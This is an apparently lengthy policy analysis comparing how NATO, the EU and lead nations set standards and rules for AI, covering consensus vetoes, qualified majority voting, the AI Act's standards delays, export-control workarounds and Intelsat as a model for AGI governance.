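A STANREC has a shorter route because it binds nobody and so needs no ratification. The committee sets a deadline for a silence procedure, and if no ally objects by then, the Standardization Office issues the recommendation. If AI testing methods changed too fast for allies to commit to them, the allies could publish them as recommendations first, since AAP-03 allows NATO to convert a STANREC into a STANAG later. The conversion would require ratification, and the original STANREC would have to cover useful practices rather than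 interoperability.

### The fast track

NATO's current rules include a quicker procedure for urgent standards, which NATO (2018) introduced in an earlier version of AAP-03. That version also cut the points at which a committee or the allies must approve a STANAG from four to three: when work starts, when ratification starts and when NATO promulgates the result. The North Atlantic Council approved the changes, so the allies agreed by consensus to remove one of their own chances to stop a standard.

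A fast-track standard goes through the same phases as any other, with deadlines as short as possible. The main difference is that NATO promulgates the standard if no ally has objected by the date the committee sets. In principle, this could happen before any ally had ratified it.

The committee checks support for a standard after it is promulgated. It sets secondary criteria, such as a minimum number of ratifications, and must review the standard within two years of promulgation. If the standard has not met the criteria by then, the committee may cancel it. For a subject like AI, it makes some sense to issue a text early and find out later who uses it.

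But the fast track keeps the veto. AAP-03 provides that no exceptional circumstance can "rule against consensus", and committees should use the procedure only exceptionally. An ally can block an urgent AI standard as easily as one on fuel. The fast track helps when allies are slow to reply, but not when one is determined to refuse.

### Revising a standard

Committees must normally review each standard at least every five years. The default was three years until 2018, when the edition that introduced the fast track lengthened it. Either interval is long for AI, but anyone with an interest can propose a change at any time, and the committee can start a revision immediately.

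A major change to a standard produces a new edition, which the allies have to ratify again. A minor change, with no significant effect on how people use the standard, produces a new version, which needs only the committee's approval.

NATO has long used new versions to keep some texts up to date. The August 2026 catalogue from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists a manual of experimental tactics, AXP-05, in its 24th version, dated December 2025. The STANAG that covers the manual dates from June 2004, so the manual has had about one new version a year without a new edition of the agreement. The same catalogue also contains a 1971 guide to mine warfare off the Belgian coast. The five-year rule therefore does not guarantee a recent text, though a committee may have reviewed the guide and decided to leave it as it is.

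An AI standard could follow AXP-05. The STANAG would oblige allies to test software by the common method and share the results in an agreed form. The standard it covers would hold details that change often, such as sample images and software formats, so the committee could update them without asking 32 governments to ratify again. The committee could not raise the pass mark this way, since that would change what allies have to do.

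### Whether silence is still a veto

Critics reply that the silence procedure only hides the veto, because any government can still stop a standard with one letter. As in the EU, the other governments may give way before anyone objects, and a record of objections would not show those concessions.

That is correct, but the number of vetoes depends on how many unhappy governments object. Suppose each of the 32 allies has an independent 5% chance of disliking a draft, and a share *q* of those that dislike it object. The chance that nobody objects is (1 − 0.05*q*)³². The draft passes 19% of the time if every unhappy ally objects, 44% if half do, and 72% if one in five does. Like the earlier numbers, these wrongly assume that allies decide independently, but they show why defenders of consensus care so much about how hard it is to object.

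Defenders say that the consequences of objecting are mainly political. An ally that objects annoys 31 others, whose help it will need on some other matter, and it has to explain itself when the draft returns to the committee. NATO traditionally does not name objectors, which softens them, at least with the public. Objectors have less anonymity inside the alliance when the text is a technical standard, because NATO records each ally's reply to a ratification request in a database. An ally that does not ratify must say whether it objects to promulgation or merely cannot apply the standard.

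Objecting also takes work. Under the Estonian guide, the defence forces formally process a paper under the silence procedure only if they want to oppose it or to stress that Estonia needs it. To object, they have to register the paper, assign a unit to it and write to the NATO Standardization Office before the deadline, while they can agree by doing nothing. This favours new standards, but silence may show only that nobody in a busy headquarters had a reason to read the text closely.

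Some governments block agreement despite the consequences. In late 2019 Turkey held up new NATO defence plans for Poland and the Baltic states because it wanted its allies to treat a Syrian Kurdish militia as terrorists. The plans did not go ahead until mid-2020. A similar dispute could delay an AI standard, although blocking a testing method would give a government much less leverage than blocking defence plans for four countries.

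An expert group that advised NATO's Secretary General in 2020 wanted to make such blockages harder. According to European Business Review, the group called consensus a cornerstone of the alliance but noted that vetoes over quarrels between individual members had become more common. It proposed finding ways round those vetoes, considering time limits for decisions in a crisis, and allowing only ministers to block a decision on behalf of a single country. Countries would keep the veto, but a minister would have to defend a refusal that an official can now deliver quietly.

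There seems to be no public count of how often allies break silence, on standards or on anything else. The best available figure is the number of documents in force. An extract from NATO's database of November 2020, which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published, lists 1,054 STANAGs, STANRECs and other covering documents. This shows that consensus can produce a large body of standards, but not how many drafts an objection stopped or how long the others took. NATO could probably work out both, because its database is meant to let allies follow the history of each document.

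## The case for majority voting, and the precedent of the EU's AI law

NATO decides by consensus, so evidence for setting technology rules by majority vote has to come from elsewhere. The obvious example is the EU, which adopted its AI Act by qualified majority in 2024.

The case for majority voting starts from Buchanan and Tullock's holdout problem, which shrinks when the other governments can act without the holdout's consent. The lawyers Matthias Goldmann and Alberto Alemanno, writing about sanctions in Verfassungsblog's *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (2026), add that a veto helps outsiders, because a foreign power has to win over only one government to stop the other 26. They also argue that the problem was not limited to Hungary. On any subject, the government with the most at stake has the strongest reason to block, and Germany has blocked sanctions against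 Israeli politicians. On AI, that would probably be a government whose companies the rule would hurt.

In a simple model, dropping the veto makes agreement much more likely. If each of 27 governments has an independent 95% chance of accepting a draft, all of them accept it 25% of the time. Under qualified majority voting, a draft can pass despite any three objectors, so the same draft would pass at least 96% of the time. The true gap is smaller because governments do not decide independently.

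### Counting states and people

The Council of the EU updates the population figures for its votes every year. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) sets the member states' total for 2026 at 452.2 million people, so the 65% needed for a qualified majority is 293.9 million.

Any 13 member states can therefore block a proposal, because the remaining 14 are one short of the 15 needed. A smaller group can block it if it has at least four members and more than 35% of the EU's population.

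| Who votes against | States | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and Italy | 3 | 46.8% | Passes |
| Germany, France, Italy and Austria | 4 | 48.9% | Fails |
| France, Italy and Austria | 3 | 30.4% | Passes |
| The 12 smallest states | 12 | 8.2% | Passes |
| The 13 smallest states | 13 | 9.6% | Fails |

Germany, France and Italy can block a law if one more state joins them, even one as small as Malta. The five largest states together have 66% of the EU's population, but they need ten others to pass a law.

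Majority rule can also end in stalemate. In June 2026 Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported a blocking minority in the Council over carbon dioxide standards for cars and vans.

### How the AI Act passed

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by the harm they could do, banning a few uses, putting strict requirements on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and leaving most others alone. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Council and the European Parliament were still working on the text. They added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and so do not fit a scheme based on uses. Under the final law, providers of most of these models have limited duties, for example on transparency, while providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have stricter ones.

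The two institutions reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after more than 37 hours of talks. France then led opposition to it. According to Briganti's *EU countries reach agreement on AI* (ANSA, 2024), France had support from Italy and Germany and objected above all to the rules on models like the one behind ChatGPT. France and Germany wanted to protect their national champions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. Austria had separate concerns about data protection.

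Those four states were enough for a blocking minority, and PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy* reported that four dissenting countries could have derailed the law. It also reported that the French economy minister's staff wanted to reopen talks with the Parliament. Belgium, which chaired the Council, replied that there was no time.

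On 30 January 2024 Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that Berlin would support the deal. France, Italy and Austria could not have blocked it by themselves on the 2026 figures, which are close to those for 2024. France agreed within days. It obtained regular updates of the threshold above which a model counts as a systemic risk, and a mention of business secrecy in the preamble. Austria sent the other governments a statement of its concerns. Agence Europe reported few last-minute changes to the text itself.

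On 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 states approved the deal. Ministers also approved it unanimously on 21 May, as Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024) reported. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over 39 months after the Commission proposed it.

Every government supported the EU's AI law, which people often cite as a success of majority voting. The governments knew they could be outvoted, and this probably limited what the reluctant ones could demand. Defenders of consensus could still take the unanimous support as evidence that the EU did not need a majority rule, but under unanimity France could have held out alone after Germany gave way, and Austria could have insisted on changes to the data protection rules. Nobody can observe how that negotiation would have gone, so the AI Act is only suggestive evidence that majority voting is faster.

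The AI Act is an even weaker precedent for an alliance that wants rules on military AI. Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the EU kept that exclusion when it amended the law in 2026. The Act does not apply to an AI tool that an army uses to choose targets, unless somebody later uses the same tool for civilian purposes.

### Standards without a veto

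The Act sets out in general terms what the provider of a high-risk system must do. It requires a system for managing risks, for example, but does not describe one in detail. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill that gap. The process has several steps:

1. The Commission requests the standards.
2. Experts from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft them.
3. The bodies' national members, such as Germany's DIN, comment and vote.
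4. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and also missed the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025.

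Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, a timetable that was tight from the start, and the drafting organisations' limited resources. He also says that no existing international work covered some of the Act's requirements, and that consensus took a long time because the joint committee responsible, JTC 21, was one of the largest and most diverse in the history of European standards.

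No country had a veto over these standards. Experts in a working group look for consensus, and the group's convenor judges whether they have reached it. The members then vote, as CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* describes. The final vote is weighted by population, according to *How we work* from CEN/TC 278, a CEN committee on transport systems. This case therefore counts against blaming the veto for slow standards. A large group that seeks consensus can take years even when it could outvote the last objector.

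By October 2025 the delay had led the two bodies to change their procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), their boards asked for a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They also decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the enquiry, an earlier round of comments and voting, went well. The committee would deal with any remaining comments in the next version. This resembles NATO's fast track, which also issues a text first and settles some questions afterwards. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the shortcut could undermine consensus.

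The first standard completed was EN 18286, on quality management. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025 and gave national members 12 weeks to vote (Leon Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and published it in July. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission listed it in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). That was about 41 months after the Commission's request, slightly longer than the AI Act had taken from proposal to entry into force.

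CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework that providers can use for governance, documentation and control throughout an AI system's life. The standard covers how a company organises its work and does not set a minimum accuracy for the AI.

The other standards were still in development in October 2026. The one on risk management did not go out for public comment until 11 September, with comments due by 11 November (DIN, 2026). EN 18286 was approved about five months after its own comment period closed, so at the same pace the risk management standard would be ready around April 2027. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does.

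The rush has also drawn criticism that the process is not open enough. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Changing the law before its deadline

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission wanted the duties to start only when support tools, including the standards, were available.

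The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The amendments they adopted in June 2026 came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late standards and to governments' delays in setting up national authorities.

The EU changed the law in a little over eight months. Because it decides on AI by majority vote, it avoided Scharpf's trap, in which a single government satisfied with an outdated rule can keep it in force. Under unanimity, any government that liked the old date, or wanted something in return for moving it, could have blocked the change and left companies with duties but no standards for meeting them.

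The amendments also tightened the law in one place, by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The provider of a general image generator breaks the ban only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

As of early December 2026, the position is as follows:

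| Part of the AI Act | Starts to apply |
|---|---|
| Banned practices in the original law | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, and the start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems used on their own, e.g. in hiring | 2 December 2027 (postponed by 16 months) |
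| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 (postponed by 12 months) |

The Act will therefore take full effect more than seven years after the Commission proposed it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus mostly postponed them without fixing the problem. A critic who wanted the protections sooner would object to the delay itself. The EU had enough votes to change the date, but it could not produce the missing standards by voting.

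### It takes unanimity to drop unanimity

The EU could pass the AI Act by qualified majority because it treated the law mainly as a regulation of its common market. Foreign and security policy has its own chapter in the treaties. Reformers want to end the unanimity rule there, but Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2026 that doing so would itself require unanimity.

Goldmann and Alemanno argue that leaders could use the passerelle clause to switch the whole field, except military and defence matters, to majority voting at once. No country would be singled out as the loser, because the change would apply equally to all. They concede that a government could probably still stop a vote by citing vital national reasons.

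In 2020 Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, proposed a limited use of qualified majority voting, to carry out a plan on human rights and democracy, but the governments did not reach a consensus on it.

Because the front door is so hard to open, governments have looked for ways round the veto.

One option is to let reluctant members stand aside. Constructive abstention allowed this for the EU's mission to Kosovo, and leaders did something similar in December 2025 when they agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion. Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia did not block the use of the EU budget to pay the interest, and in exchange they did not have to contribute. In *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto*, the economist Daniel Gros (2025) put their combined saving at only about €80 million a year and thought the episode might mark the beginning of the end of unanimity.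 That was premature, because standing aside works only while the reluctant government is willing to do it. Nuttall (2026), in *11 EU members push to curb foreign policy vetoes*, reported that within months Hungary's Viktor Orbán blocked the loan over a dispute with Kyiv about an oil pipeline.

A more robust method is to make the decision under a part of the EU treaties that already allows majority voting. EU members used to have to renew the freeze on the Russian central bank's assets unanimously every six months, so any one of them could have ended it. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority. Gros wrote that Hungary and its partners chose not to object, but under Article 122 a single objection could not have blocked the decision. The EU had also used trade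 policy, another area decided by qualified majority, to phase out Russian fossil fuels, and in the summer of 2026 some governments tried the same route to restrict goods from Israeli settlements.

The law limits this, because the EU's Court of Justice decides which part of the treaties a measure belongs to by looking at its content and aims. A rule on which AI products companies may export could plausibly count as trade policy, while a rule on how soldiers use AI to select targets almost certainly could not.

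Leaders have sometimes adopted non-binding texts without the objector's support. Since March 2025, the president of the European Council has issued statements endorsed by 26 governments but not by Hungary. A declaration of principles on AI could take the same form.

### The letter of September 2026

Orbán's election defeat in 2026 raised hopes of a bigger change. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen renewed a call for majority voting in foreign policy, but by late April Table.Media's *Why there will be no end to the unanimity requirement* (2026) reported that smaller members were holding it back.

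In early September, eleven governments wrote to Kaja Kallas, the EU's current foreign policy chief. They were Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. The governments praised the EU's culture of consensus but warned that, if it prevented action, "we will have legitimacy but not strength". They wanted more use of constructive abstention and an end to linking foreign-policy decisions to unrelated disputes. They also wanted any government that blocked a decision to have to give "valid and well-founded reasons", and asked the EU to examine the treaty clauses that allow a switch to majority voting.

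Most of this would keep the veto but make it more embarrassing to use, much like the 2020 proposal that only ministers should be able to block a NATO decision. The 11 signatories have 62.5% of the EU's population, but they would have been four states short even under qualified majority voting.

### Why smaller states resist

Smaller members have traditionally seen unanimity as a safeguard against decisions by the largest, and none of the three Baltic states signed the letter. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania together have 1.35% of the EU's population. Each can block a decision that requires unanimity, but to block one under qualified majority voting, all three would need to be joined by ten more states or by a group that included some of the largest.

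The Baltic case also shows why it is hard to choose between unanimity and majority voting. Unanimity hurts these countries when another member uses it to block sanctions on Russia, but it would also let them stop the larger members from agreeing to a softer line towards Moscow.

Goldmann and Alemanno reply that the safeguard is mostly an illusion. They argue that large states can insist on their sensitive interests, while small ones face pressure to give way and have to save their vetoes for what matters most. The exception is a government that, like Orbán's, no longer cares about its standing. They think small states would have more say if nobody had a veto. This is plausible for routine questions, but less convincing for a government that expects to need its veto once, on a matter of national survival, and would accept many small defeats to keep it.

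Enlargement complicates the bargain further. Nuttall cites an analysis by the Danish think tank EUROPA, which found that each new round of members would reduce the influence of France and Germany, and that Ukraine's entry would create new possible blocking minorities. That gives the two largest members a reason to change the thresholds soon. Under a Franco-German proposal, a law would need the support of 60% of states representing 60% of the population. With today's 27 members, 11 states could block a law instead of 13, but a group blocking by population would need to represent more than 40% of it. Small states would gain some blocking power and large ones would lose some, which might make it easier to win support for the change.

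### Why NATO could not copy the rule

NATO might find it legally easier than the EU to give up unanimity, because NATO's consensus rule is mostly custom. But the allies would have to agree by consensus to drop it, and a majority vote would mean something quite different in NATO than in the EU.

When the Council of the EU outvotes a government, courts in all 27 countries still have to apply the resulting law. The Commission can take a government that ignores the law to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines. The outvoted government usually complies anyway, because it wants to stay in the common market and expects to win other votes. NATO has no such laws, courts or common market, so if 24 of the 32 allies voted for a common way of testing military AI, the other eight could still refuse to apply it.

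Weighting votes by population would also be a problem. The United States has roughly 35% of the alliance's population and a much larger share of its military power. Under the EU's formula, it could block nearly anything with the support of three allies, but the other 31 could outvote it if it stood alone. Any US government would probably refuse to be outvoted on the use of its own weapons. The EU does not impose this on its members either, since it decides defence matters by unanimity and excludes military systems from the AI Act.

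NATO could copy a smaller part of the rule. A STANAG commits only the allies that ratify it, so the alliance could let a qualified majority override an objection to promulgation and leave the objector free to ignore the standard. This would not require a court. An ally could no longer stop the others from sharing a standard among themselves, even one that harmed it, for instance by shutting its companies out of their contracts. AAP-03 currently rules out overriding an objection in this way.

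## The case for letting lead nations go first

A government can write a standard for its own armed forces without asking its allies, put it into its contracts and invite others to use it. Allies can still veto the standard's adoption by the alliance, but they can't delay the start of work, and a reluctant ally can wait to see whether the standard works well. This approach contributed to NATO's AI principles of October 2021, since the Pentagon had adopted a similar set 20 months earlier.

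A standard set by lead nations spreads only if other countries have a reason to copy it. Economists have studied the same problem among companies that must choose between rival plugs, file formats or phone networks.

### Committees, leaders and a mixture

The economists Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared three ways of arriving at a shared standard:

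- In a committee, the parties negotiate, and nobody commits to a design until they agree.
- Under market leadership, nobody negotiates. One party commits to its own design and the others follow. This fails if two parties commit to different designs at the same time.
- In a hybrid, the parties negotiate, but any of them may go ahead alone.

"Coordination Through Committees and Markets" (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) finds that a committee is slower than market leadership but more likely to produce a common standard, and that it does better overall even allowing for the delay. A hybrid of the two does better still.

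For example, suppose allies A and B each have their own method of testing drone software. Both would rather share a method than keep separate ones, but each would prefer to share its own. The numbers below are invented, and the structure follows a game in *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011).

| | B uses A's method | B uses B's method |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's method | A gets 10, B gets 6 | Each gets 2 |
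| A uses B's method | Each gets 0 | A gets 6, B gets 10 |

Suppose that every round of delay takes 10% off the value of the outcome, and that neither ally is a recognised leader. Each has to guess what the other will do. If they behave alike, and neither can gain by changing its behaviour, the results are as follows:

| Arrangement | Chance of a shared method | Average length | Average value to each ally |
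|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone, no talks | 62% | 1.2 rounds | 5.6 |
| Committee | 100% | 3.7 rounds | 6.3 |
| Meetings alternating with chances to act alone | 83% | 1.8 rounds | 6.5 |

Without talks, the allies often act at the same moment and end up with incompatible methods. In the committee they always agree in the end, but each waits for the other to give in, and the chance that a given ally gives in at any one meeting is only 14%. If they can also act alone between meetings, the chance rises to 25%, because an ally that holds out may find that the other has gone first, or that both have gone and lost the benefit of sharing a method.

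This is the best theoretical argument for lead nations, and it also supports having a committee. The others settle sooner when somebody might go ahead without them. Farrell and Saloner also found that the more coordination matters relative to the parties' conflicting preferences, the more the hybrid resembles a committee.

The result changes if everyone accepts A as the leader. A adopts its method, B follows at once, and A gets 10 while B gets 6. B gives up only 0.3, because it could expect 6.3 from the committee. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2009) note that this outcome is plausible where one player is the obvious standard-setter, as IBM once was in computers and AT&T in American telephones. In NATO that player would be the United States.

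The weakness of letting a lead nation go first is that its method may not be the best one. In the 2009 model, each side knows how good its own proposal is but not how good the other's is. The side with the better proposal has more to gain from holding out, so the better proposal wins, but only after a delay that reveals which one it is. If both sides care mainly about winning, the delay gets so long that tossing a coin can be better. Like a coin toss, following a lead nation avoids the delay, but the nation's method wins because of its size, so the allies don't learn whether a better one was available.

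There is little real evidence on which route works best, as Farrell and Simcoe acknowledged in 2011. They cite an estimate that about 44% of the compatibility standards in a typical laptop came from consortia (small groups of firms that choose their own members), 36% from formally accredited bodies and 20% from companies acting alone.

Letting leaders go first causes trouble when there are two of them. In 1988 AT&T and Sun Microsystems began to merge versions of the Unix operating system, and rivals including IBM and DEC, fearing that the pair would control the result, set up the Open Software Foundation to build a competing version. Instead of waiting for consensus among everyone affected, the Foundation's staff would choose the best technology on offer and license finished code. In *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization*, written that December, Saloner (1988) thought this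 could be much quicker than a committee, but expected users to put off buying while the two camps fought. He also saw a drawback that applies to alliances. Consensus is slow, but it makes the parties likely to use what they agreed, whereas a large company that kept losing the Foundation's decisions might leave.

### Two smaller groups inside NATO

The NATO Innovation Fund is a €1 billion venture capital fund that buys stakes in technology start-ups. Allied leaders agreed in June 2021 to set it up, and 22 governments committed to it a year later. It began work in August 2023 and announced its first investments in June 2024, three years after the decision. Twenty-four of the 32 allies now pay into it. The eight that do not are the United States, Canada, France, Albania, Croatia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovenia.

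Under consensus, any one of those eight could have refused to let the fund carry NATO's name. None did, presumably because the fund cost them nothing. The fund also shows how a smaller group can apply a text that everyone agreed. According to the NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026), it assesses each company against NATO's Principles of Responsible Use before investing and reviews compliance every year. In effect, it has turned a page of principles into an investor's checklist without 32 governments having to negotiate each line. The smaller group still answers to the larger one to some extent. NATO (2026) reported that the fund's managers attended a North Atlantic Council meeting on 4 November 2026.

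Federated Mission Networking is closer to what a shared AI standard would involve. In Afghanistan, the countries fighting alongside the United States had their own secret computer networks, which could not exchange data. In 2010 the coalition connected them through the Afghanistan Mission Network, which relied heavily on an American system. NATO then used the lessons to design Federated Mission Networking, so that countries could connect their networks at the start of the next operation instead of years into it. The North Atlantic Council endorsed the plan in early 2015, more than four years after the Afghan network started.

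Countries choose whether to join and how much to take part. A country can build its own part of the network, connect to another country's, or send staff who use another country's terminals. Most NATO allies have joined, as have non-members such as Australia, Austria and Switzerland. The group plans to issue a numbered set of technical specifications, called a "spiral", about every two years, whereas NATO by default reviews its standards every five years.

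Both projects needed one consensus decision at the start and none of the usual kind afterwards, which saved time. But neither was quick, and the network had an advantage because a war had already made the problem clear to everyone.

### A declaration that anyone could sign

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague on 16 February 2023, without asking any alliance to approve it. On 1 November the White House said that 31 other countries had endorsed a revised text, and by late November 2024 the total was 58. That total included most NATO members but not China, Russia or India.

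The declaration went from a first draft to 31 endorsements in less than nine months, which is fast. But it is not legally binding, and its measures are general. For example, senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses, and people should be able to switch off a system that misbehaves.

The November version also dropped the February version's commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nobody had a veto, but a lead nation that wants many signatories still has to consider what they will sign. That reduces the advantage of lead nations over a consensus body, though a lead nation can decide for itself when it has enough signatures and stop seeking more.

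### Export controls when Russia could block the list

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the clearest case of governments working around a veto. Its 42 members, including Russia, use common lists of weapons and sensitive technologies to control their own exports, and they change the lists by consensus. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked most of the new controls that Western governments wanted.

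So they adopted the controls as national laws. Spain restricted exports of quantum computers in 2023, and France, Britain and Canada did so in 2024. Their rules started at the same unusual threshold of 34 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), a sign that officials had set it together. The United States followed in September 2024 with rules on quantum computers, chip-making tools and some other items. It waived its licence requirement for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Only a handful qualified at first, but the waiver gave the rest a commercial reason to catch up. In November 2025, about two and a half years after Spain acted, the EU put many of the blocked items on its common list, so that the controls applied in all 27 member states.

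The United States was a more forceful leader on chips. On 7 October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American equipment makers complained that their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell there. Japan's matching rules took effect in July 2023, nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch rules followed that September. In 2024 Washington was still pressing Germany and South Korea to do more.

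Here the leader bore a cost until others joined, but it could press them to join sooner because foreign chip-making machines contain American parts and software. A country that went first with a rule on testing military AI would have less leverage, but it could still use a similar waiver. If it offered to accept the test results of any ally using its method, the method would become more useful to each ally as more of them adopted it.

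None of the lead countries in these cases got everyone to follow, which a consensus body would have counted as failure. Incomplete participation matters a great deal for export controls, because buyers can go to any country that has not joined. It matters less for a shared test method, since five allies that fly most of the drones can gain from sharing results even if 27 others stay out.

### Intelsat as a model for advanced AI

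The most ambitious version of the idea concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests that if governments ever build AGI together, they could learn from the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

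President Kennedy publicly committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961. Congress created a company, COMSAT, in August 1962 to work with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries signed interim agreements founding Intelsat. It launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the globe in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

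Members put in capital, but their votes depended on how much they were expected to use the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. That gave the United States 60.1%, and a cap on new members' votes meant that its share could never fall below 50.5%. The Americans could therefore block anything, but they could not decide everything:

1. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American support plus another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree.
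2. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days.

In Intelsat, the Europeans could hold up a launch for two months but could not stop it if the other three sided with Washington. NATO has no such time limit on an ally's objection. In practice, Intelsat took most decisions unanimously.

The interim deal allowed a quick start but came with a promise to renegotiate. Talks on permanent agreements began in 1969 and produced a text in 1971, which took effect in February 1973. That process took four years, compared with two for the interim deal. The new terms capped the American vote at 40%, took management of the system away from COMSAT and made it easier to set up regional satellite networks.

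Forethought gives three reasons why the first Intelsat deal was quick. The United States badly wanted a success in the space race. It negotiated with a few allies and kept the UN out, partly because it expected the Soviet Union to cause delay there. And the parties could put off their disagreements. Forethought thinks the model could suit AI because it gives Washington enough control to want to take part, while its allies get the technology and some real influence. It argues only that Intelsat deserves consideration alongside the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and the CERN physics laboratory, and does not claim that governments should build AGI jointly.

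In January 2026 William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, went further in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which draws heavily on Intelsat and includes draft treaty text. He thinks most of the benefit would come from a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

The 2025 report itself lists several differences between satellites and AI. AI matters more to armed forces, so the United States may be less willing to share it, and US export laws might forbid sharing it. Governments did much of the early work on satellites, whereas private companies lead in AI. The United States also depends more on its allies than it did in the 1960s, because Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that nobody else can supply. That gives the allies more reason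 to bargain hard, whereas Intelsat came together quickly partly because they had so little to bargain with. Forethought suggests limiting full membership to a small group, perhaps the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence.

Renegotiation is a harder problem. In 1964 all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was willing to trade later influence for early control. Forethought concedes that the United States might not make that trade for AI if it expected its lead to grow. Early decisions could also matter far more with AI. A badly chosen satellite orbit would have meant an expensive second launch, but a mistake in setting the aims of a system more capable than its makers might be impossible to correct nine years later.

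The United States backed Intelsat to win over other countries during the Cold War. When that motive faded, so did American support. In 2001 the members privatised the organisation.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The precedents above mostly depended on the United States wanting others to join. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth quoted that line at the start of the Pentagon's new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). The strategy requires the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to have the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

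The Pentagon also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless a law imposes it, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Emil Michael, who heads the Pentagon's research and engineering, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era." A NATO standard would usually be a requirement the board could waive.

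On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum and extended the policy to the intelligence agencies. The new memorandum argues for speed on the grounds that competitors are already using AI and autonomous weapons "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", so American restraint would not make war more humane. It says earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. It also argues that better AI protects American troops and allows more precise operations that harm fewer civilians, and that soldiers must be sure no company or enemy can switch off a tool mid-mission.

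If a good AI system would reduce targeting mistakes, more people are harmed by those mistakes during every month that paperwork delays it, though nobody counts them. A standard written for last year's models might also exclude this year's safer ones.

The memorandum still sets standards. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", commanders remain accountable, and agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons and ordered yearly reviews of it. On paper, a lead nation could offer its allies this sort of fast, regularly revised national standard.

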